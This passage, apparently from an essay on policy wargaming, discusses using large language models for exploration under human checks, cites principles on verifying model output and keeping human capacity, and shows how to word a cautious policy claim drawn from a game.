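An unreliable model can be used for exploration because every idea gets a separate check. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), written for policymakers, recommends treating a model's output as unverified until someone has compared it with original sources and tested it against human expertise. It also recommends that institutions keep the ability to do the work without the model. For a wargaming office, that means having people who can umpire a turn if the model's developer withdraws a version or changes its terms.

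When a wargame is used to support policy advice, the sponsor should also require a named official to accept responsibility for the recommendation and be able to defend it without citing the game. Game logs cannot meet this requirement. The sponsor should not use its own staff as umpires. Before play, it should write down which result would change its mind, because if no result would, the money is better spent on something else.

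The adviser's sentence about convoys would then have to change. The Maravel game could support this version: "In one game, cutters turned back three tankers and two destroyers, on a ruling that could have gone the other way. The players hadn't planned for Red to block ships without boarding them, so we asked the navy whether ten cutters could do it." The navy's answer belongs in the next sentence, and the minister should give it more weight than the game.
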